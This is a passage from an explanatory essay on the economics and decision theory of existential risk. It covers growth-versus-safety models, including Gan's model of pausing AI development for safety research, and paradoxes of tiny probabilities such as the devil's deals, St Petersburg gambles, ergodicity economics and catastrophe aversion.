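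Poor societies in the model spend nothing on existential safety, because extra consumption is worth too much to them. As they get richer, it matters less and the future becomes worth more, so they start to buy safety. What happens in the long run depends on risk aversion:

- Above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving for ever.
- At exactly 1, the risk falls as 1/t, which is too slow.
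- Below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero.

When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so economic growth cannot offset a constant risk for ever. The same ceiling makes rich people willing to remove the risk, because consuming more would add little to their utility and they could lose everything in a catastrophe.

The simulation uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and technology that grows by 2% a year. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today, peaks about 25 years from now and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving forever. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

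This safety is expensive. In the long run, the risk falls by 0.4% a year, while the share of possible consumption that people keep falls by 1.2% a year. After three centuries at that rate, the share would be 3% of its starting level. People would still get richer, by 0.8% a year, but nearly all of the economy would go toward protecting them. Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they note that this excludes the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons.

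Slow growth in technology may not be enough for humanity to survive. With the simulation's settings, the risks have a finite sum only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Cubic growth, Sittler's best case for the long run, would therefore leave humanity no chance of surviving forever.

### When faster growth raises the risk

In the latest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare growth rates by the total risk they produce. They conclude that the safest rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth improves both prosperity and the chance of survival.

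Only transition risk can make growth too fast. If each step carries the same risk however quickly people take it, speed doesn't change the total transition risk. In passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the December 2025 version adds the case where the risk rises more than in proportion to the speed of experimentation. Faster growth then increases transition risk, so the safest growth rate is finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

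Suppose the state risk is 1% per decade. At a speed of one step per decade, each step adds a transition risk of 0.25%, and this risk per step rises in proportion to speed.

| Steps per decade | State risk per step | Transition risk per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.125% | 2.125% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1% | 1.25% |

Two steps per decade is the safest speed. If there were no state risk at all, the safest course would be to stop altogether.

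Good policy can make faster progress safer. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether it protects against one risky biological experiment or ten, so the total cost is lower if the experiments all happen at once. Safety equipment doesn't have this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own.

Speeding up only the dangerous technologies, however, can make it impossible to survive forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a world where protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and divide the risk by the square of time. If the danger grows with the square root of time, the total risk is finite and people may survive forever. If faster progress makes the danger grow with time to the power of 1.5, the total risk is infinite and people can't survive forever.

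Growth can also shorten humanity's expected future when risk aversion is below 1. At 0.7, with the simulation's other settings, the risk settles at 0.3% a year, which gives an expected future of about 330 years. Stopping at today's 0.1% would give 1,000. (Utility would grow by 0.3% a year in the long run, just enough to break even.)

The benefits of wealth depend on governments responding to danger roughly as they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. 2PM offers executives a much simpler lesson: "risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But in the economic model, risk would rise without limit in a society that grew without ever spending on safety.

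### Using a delay to learn

Researchers can use a slowdown to learn how to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the danger from advanced AI into state and transition risk in the same way, but adds a stock of safety knowledge that researchers can build up. An AI company in his model splits its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable and making them safer. The safety knowledge also protects later systems.

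His scenario takes its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control along the way. Life afterwards would have to be four times as good for this gamble to break even.

Gan proves that if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a constant smaller share of computing power raises total risk, because it adds time at every dangerous stage and removes none of the steps. One proposed set of limits would stretch the 18 months to 30 and raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This matches Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account of state risk.

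The result reverses if the research works. Suppose the company spends a year putting all its computing power into safety and then follows the original path, using its spare capacity for more safety work. Customers would get nothing for the whole 30 months. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%. If it is only 69% as productive, the chance falls to 8%. Life would then need to be between 2% and 9% better to offset the risk, rather than four times as good.

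Even a pause without any learning can help in this model if it comes early. The system in use during the pause is still fairly safe, and computing power keeps growing, so the company later passes through the more dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it. Gan assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed. If risk rises faster than speed, the rush to catch up could make even an early pause harmful.

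## Rising expected utility alongside almost certain catastrophe

Growth above the break-even rate makes life better for survivors without making anyone more likely to survive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% per period and utility grows by 5% per period. Expected utility then rises by 2.9% each period and after 100 periods is about 17 times today's, but by then there is an 87% chance that the catastrophe has happened.

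| Periods from now | Chance of having survived | Utility if survived (today = 1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 36% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 131.5 | 17.4 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 17,300 | 304 |
| 500 | 1 in 24,400 | 39 billion | 1.6 million |

The average depends on a shrinking share of surviving worlds whose utility keeps growing. Among 1,000 separate worlds on this path, about 133 are intact after 100 periods. Each of those has a utility of 131.5 and the rest have zero, so the average is 17.4. After 500 periods, expected utility is 1.6 million per world, but there is only a 4% chance that even one of the 1,000 is intact. The median outcome is zero from the 35th period onwards.

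### The case for accepting the risk

Compare this path with a safe world where utility stays at 1, and consider only how good life will be in some distant period. The argument for preferring the risky path has five premises:

1. The utility scale already includes people's attitude to risk, so a 5% improvement exactly makes up for a 4.8% chance of catastrophe.
2. A 98% chance of the better life is therefore better than the present life for certain.
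3. The same exchange is worthwhile at any starting probability. If people have a 50% chance of some good life, a 49% chance of a life 5% better is preferable.
4. If every exchange in a series is an improvement, the last position is better than the first.
5. Utility can keep rising by 5% for as long as the series lasts.

So a 13% chance of a life worth 131.5 is better than today's life for certain, and a 1 in 24,400 chance of a life worth 39 billion is better still.

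Someone who would refuse the 13% chance isn't necessarily irrational. On this scale, refusing means that they value the better life at less than 7.5 times today's, so their utility hasn't grown by 5% a period. A defender of expected utility can therefore accept the refusal and reject the assumed growth rate. But this defence makes the argument less useful in practice, because nobody has a settled view about which lives would be worth 131 times their own, let alone 39 billion times.

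### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

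Each deal seems too good to refuse. At a risk of 0.1%, break-even growth is about 0.1%, and the devil offers 900%. Yet hardly anyone thinks the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A timid theory sometimes permits people to turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of success.
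- A reckless theory ranks a minute chance of some enormous gain above any good thing that is certain.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the payoff can make up for each small fall in probability. A chain of such steps leads from certainty down to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the beginning, so the theory is reckless.

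Maximising expected utility is reckless if utility has no ceiling. One example is the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected utility would therefore swap any prize, however large, for a ticket to play again, even though the new prize would also be finite.

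Reckless people also face a problem with infinite payoffs. If they prefer any chance, however tiny, of a long enough finite life to a guaranteed century of life, they must also prefer the same chance of an endless life. They would then choose the century only if they had proof that endless life is impossible.

Dropping transitivity avoids both problems, but it also removes the usual basis for choosing. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can keep exchanging one for another and never reach an option they are content to keep.

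### Double or nothing

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put a similar series of bets to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing.

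Bankman-Fried's caveats were that the second Earth must not be somewhere humanity would have settled anyway, and that it is hard to know whether the offer is genuine. He then set these aside. He never gave an unqualified yes, but when Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

At a 49% risk, value must grow by 96% a round to break even. In this game it grows by 100%, so the expected number of Earths rises by 2% a round. After ten rounds, the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that any Earth remains is only 1 in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected number is 7.2 and the chance that any remains is about 1 in 10^29. Bankman-Fried's "enormously valuable existence" is possible but very unlikely.

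A gambler who keeps staking everything loses all earlier winnings in one bad round, whereas a catastrophe takes away only the future, because it cannot undo the lives people have already lived. Comparisons between such bets and humanity's future often miss this difference.

In Cowen's game, the time between rounds determines whether people get to live on the new Earths before risking them. If they play ten rounds in an afternoon, nobody has lived on the new Earths before the next round puts them at stake. If they live for a century before each round and another after the tenth, those centuries count whatever happens later. Over those 11 centuries, a world that never plays gets 11 Earth-centuries of life. Playing raises the average to 12.2, but the median is only three, and there is an 87% chance of getting fewer than 11.

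The difference matters more when the risk per period is small. On the path with 2% risk and 5% growth, the total utility that people live through in 100 periods averages 583, compared with 100 in a safe world that never improves. The median is about 89, and the risky path has a 48% chance of beating the safe world, even though there is an 87% chance that no utility remains by the hundredth period. Over 1,000 periods, the chance of beating the safe world falls to 20%, because most worlds on the risky path end too soon to catch up.

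### A limit on how good things can get

People who reject recklessness can deny that utility rises without limit. Earlier limits came from diminishing returns to consumption, but more people or longer lives could still add value. To avoid recklessness altogether, the limit must apply to everything that makes the future good.

Even then, a high ceiling permits extreme gambles. If the best possible future is 100 times as good as today's, a gamble with any chance above 1% of reaching it is better than keeping today's life for certain. A ceiling rules out the later exchanges with the devil, but it protects people from a likely catastrophe only if the ceiling is close to what they already have.

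A low ceiling also has strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the value of helping people could depend on what happened in remote galaxies long ago. If enough happiness existed there to bring the universe's total value near the ceiling, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would add almost no value. They also consider a coin toss where heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, raising the prize to 10^80 years could not make up for one more second of misery on tails.

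Their argument about a rescue lottery applies to every timid theory. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer can make it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it runs, it will save only 999. That looks like an obvious improvement. The engineer can repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual number saved by ten and subtracting one life from the number saved in the 1% of cases. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves none. Someone who is timid about numbers of this size must prefer the original machine, and so must either reject one of the changes or give up transitivity.

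### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to avoid recklessness is to treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible. The dying person would then stop trading once the chance of success fell below some threshold. But with a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the path with a 2% risk per period still looks better for 569 periods, by which time catastrophe is 99.999% likely.

The rule can also lead someone to ignore a likely catastrophe. A risk of one in a million a year is below the threshold, so someone who makes a new decision each year would ignore it every time, even though the chance of catastrophe over a million years is 63%. Someone who made one decision for the whole million years would take that 63% chance into account.

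The same problem arises with good outcomes. A ten-year extension of life could unfold in so many slightly different ways that each one is extremely unlikely. If people ignore each one separately, they ignore the whole extension. Beckstead and Thomas therefore reformulate the rule so that it disregards the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. The new rule doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are divided. But under it, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

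### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows people to care about more than a gamble's average utility. If a gamble gives utility u with probability p and otherwise nothing, a cautious person can value it at p^k × u instead of p × u, with k above 1. If k is 1.5, a 50% chance of 100 units is worth 35.4 units, so the person would prefer 36 units for certain.

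Applied to the expected utility of single periods as seen from today, this changes the break-even condition to

(1 + g)(1 − r)^k = 1.

To offset a 2% risk, utility must grow by 3.1% per period if k is 1.5, 4.1% if k is 2 and 6.2% if k is 3. Growth of 5% is therefore enough for mildly cautious people but not for very cautious ones. Faster growth would be enough for them too, so this approach raises the growth needed to justify accepting near-certain catastrophe but doesn't rule out accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas show that the approach remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit.

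Extra caution can also count against survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor choosing between two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. Without a donation, the probabilities are:

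| Future | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | about 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

Each unit of utility is a year of extremely happy life. The Happy Future Fund leaves the relative chances of the other three futures unchanged if humanity survives. A donation to it is worth about a billion such years by ordinary expected utility, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

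With k at 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million, and the miserable one gets about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, so on this measure it does more harm than good, and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew argues that even people who are comfortable with risk may have to accept this. He compares them to the leader of eight climbers tied to one rope. Five want to go on, three want to turn back, and a fall would badly injure them all. He thinks the leader should turn back, because cautious people's wishes deserve extra weight when others may be seriously harmed. He takes no position on whether people should accept the conclusion about extinction or treat it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind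 it.

The conclusion depends on some possible future being worse than extinction. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, giving more weight to bad outcomes makes people more eager to prevent it. Even if miserable futures are included, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that cautious people might do better to work directly against the dangers humanity would face in a long future than to support either charity. It also points out that present actions affect who will exist later and how those people feel about risk, which makes it hard to choose on their behalf as the climber does for her companions.

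### Judging by growth along one path

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators argue that people should maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth rather than an average over possible outcomes, an approach they call ergodicity economics. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, consider a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round.

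After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131.5 times the starting amount, while typical wealth is about 0.5% of it, and 14% of gamblers are ahead. Peters and Adamou call a process ergodic if the average over many parallel cases equals the average over time in a single case. This gamble isn't ergodic, and they argue that a lone gambler has no reason to care about an average that includes other people's luck. The point seems to apply even more strongly to humanity, which has only one future and can't benefit from success in imaginary ones.

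A gambler who stakes everything each round is ruined sooner or later, but can avoid this by staking only part of their wealth. In 1956, John Kelly worked out what share to bet for the fastest long-run growth. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that for a double-or-nothing bet with a probability p of winning, this share is 2p − 1. At Bankman-Fried's 51%, that means staking 2% of one's wealth each round, which gives typical growth of only 0.02% a round.

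Humanity can't risk only 2% of itself on a technology that might kill everyone. When the whole future is at stake, the growth rule forbids any risk of catastrophe, however small the risk or large the reward. It also can't rank one constant risk against another, because a 10% risk per century and a one-in-a-billion risk per century lead to the same long-run result, even though people would last about a hundred million times longer at the lower risk.

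Defenders of expected utility think the approach attacks a claim they never made. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) says that expected utility ranks choices before their outcomes are known, and nobody has to experience the average. It applies to a one-time decision, so it requires no parallel worlds and no assumption about what happens over time.

They also give an example in which the growth rule leads to ruin. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. In the first option, each round is certain to divide their wealth by 1,000, so they end with less than a cent. In the second, each round has a 99.99% chance of multiplying it by ten and a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. The second option gives them a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But the small chance of dividing their wealth by so much makes its average growth rate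 worse, so the growth rule favours the first.

Maximising growth also maximises expected utility if utility is logarithmic and wealth grows by multiplication. An investor with this utility has a risk aversion of 1 and follows Kelly's advice. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that an investor with a risk aversion of 2 should put only half as much into a risky asset. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011, first published in 1979), Paul Samuelson accepted that the Kelly investor will almost certainly end up richer in a long enough game, but still preferred to follow his own tastes for risk. A very high chance of finishing ahead doesn't determine how much a person should mind the cases where they finish behind.

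Toda mainly complains that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions. Peters and Adamou answer that it predicts people will take different risks depending on how their wealth grows. The experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* supports this. Its subjects behaved as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses were multiplicative, and roughly linear utility when they were additive. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, think the multiplicative gambles may have been harder to judge, which would also make people more careful. Either way, the experiment tested how people bet small sums, so it can't establish how much extinction risk they ought to accept.

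### Aversion to catastrophe

The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber still use the average, but they also let society care about how widely possible histories vary. Their approach treats all generations equally, yet a society especially averse to catastrophes can discount the future substantially even if the risk of extinction is almost zero.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let X be the total utility of a whole history, and let society maximise the expected value of

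1 − e^(−aX),

where a is a positive number that measures its aversion to catastrophe. An extra unit of utility then matters more in a history that ends early, because that history has a smaller total. People who live a thousand periods from now exist only if history has already been long, so extra utility for them always goes to a history that is doing well.

If each period is worth 1 and the risk is constant, the weight on an extra unit of utility changes from one period to the next by a factor of

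(1 − r)e^(−a).

If a is 1% and the risk of catastrophe is one in a million per period, society discounts later utility by about 1% per period, which is ten thousand times the risk. Reducing the risk further barely changes the discount rate. But if the risk is exactly zero, every history lasts equally long and there is no discounting.

This society would turn down the path with 2% risk and 5% growth, because over 100 periods it scores 0.57 on the formula, while a safe world that never improves scores 0.63. Ordinary expected utility is higher on the risky path, at 583 compared with 100 for the safe world.

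The drawback is again a ceiling, because the formula can never exceed 1. A history of 1,000 safe periods at today's level already scores so close to 1 that no improvement could justify a risk above 1 in 22,000 of losing it all. The right amount of caution therefore depends heavily on the choice of a, which can't be determined by measuring extinction risk. Climate policy raises the same difficulty. Méjean et al. cite later work by Bommier and co-authors, which found that when pollution could cause a catastrophic collapse, the way a model represents risk aversion greatly changes how much pollution society should prevent.
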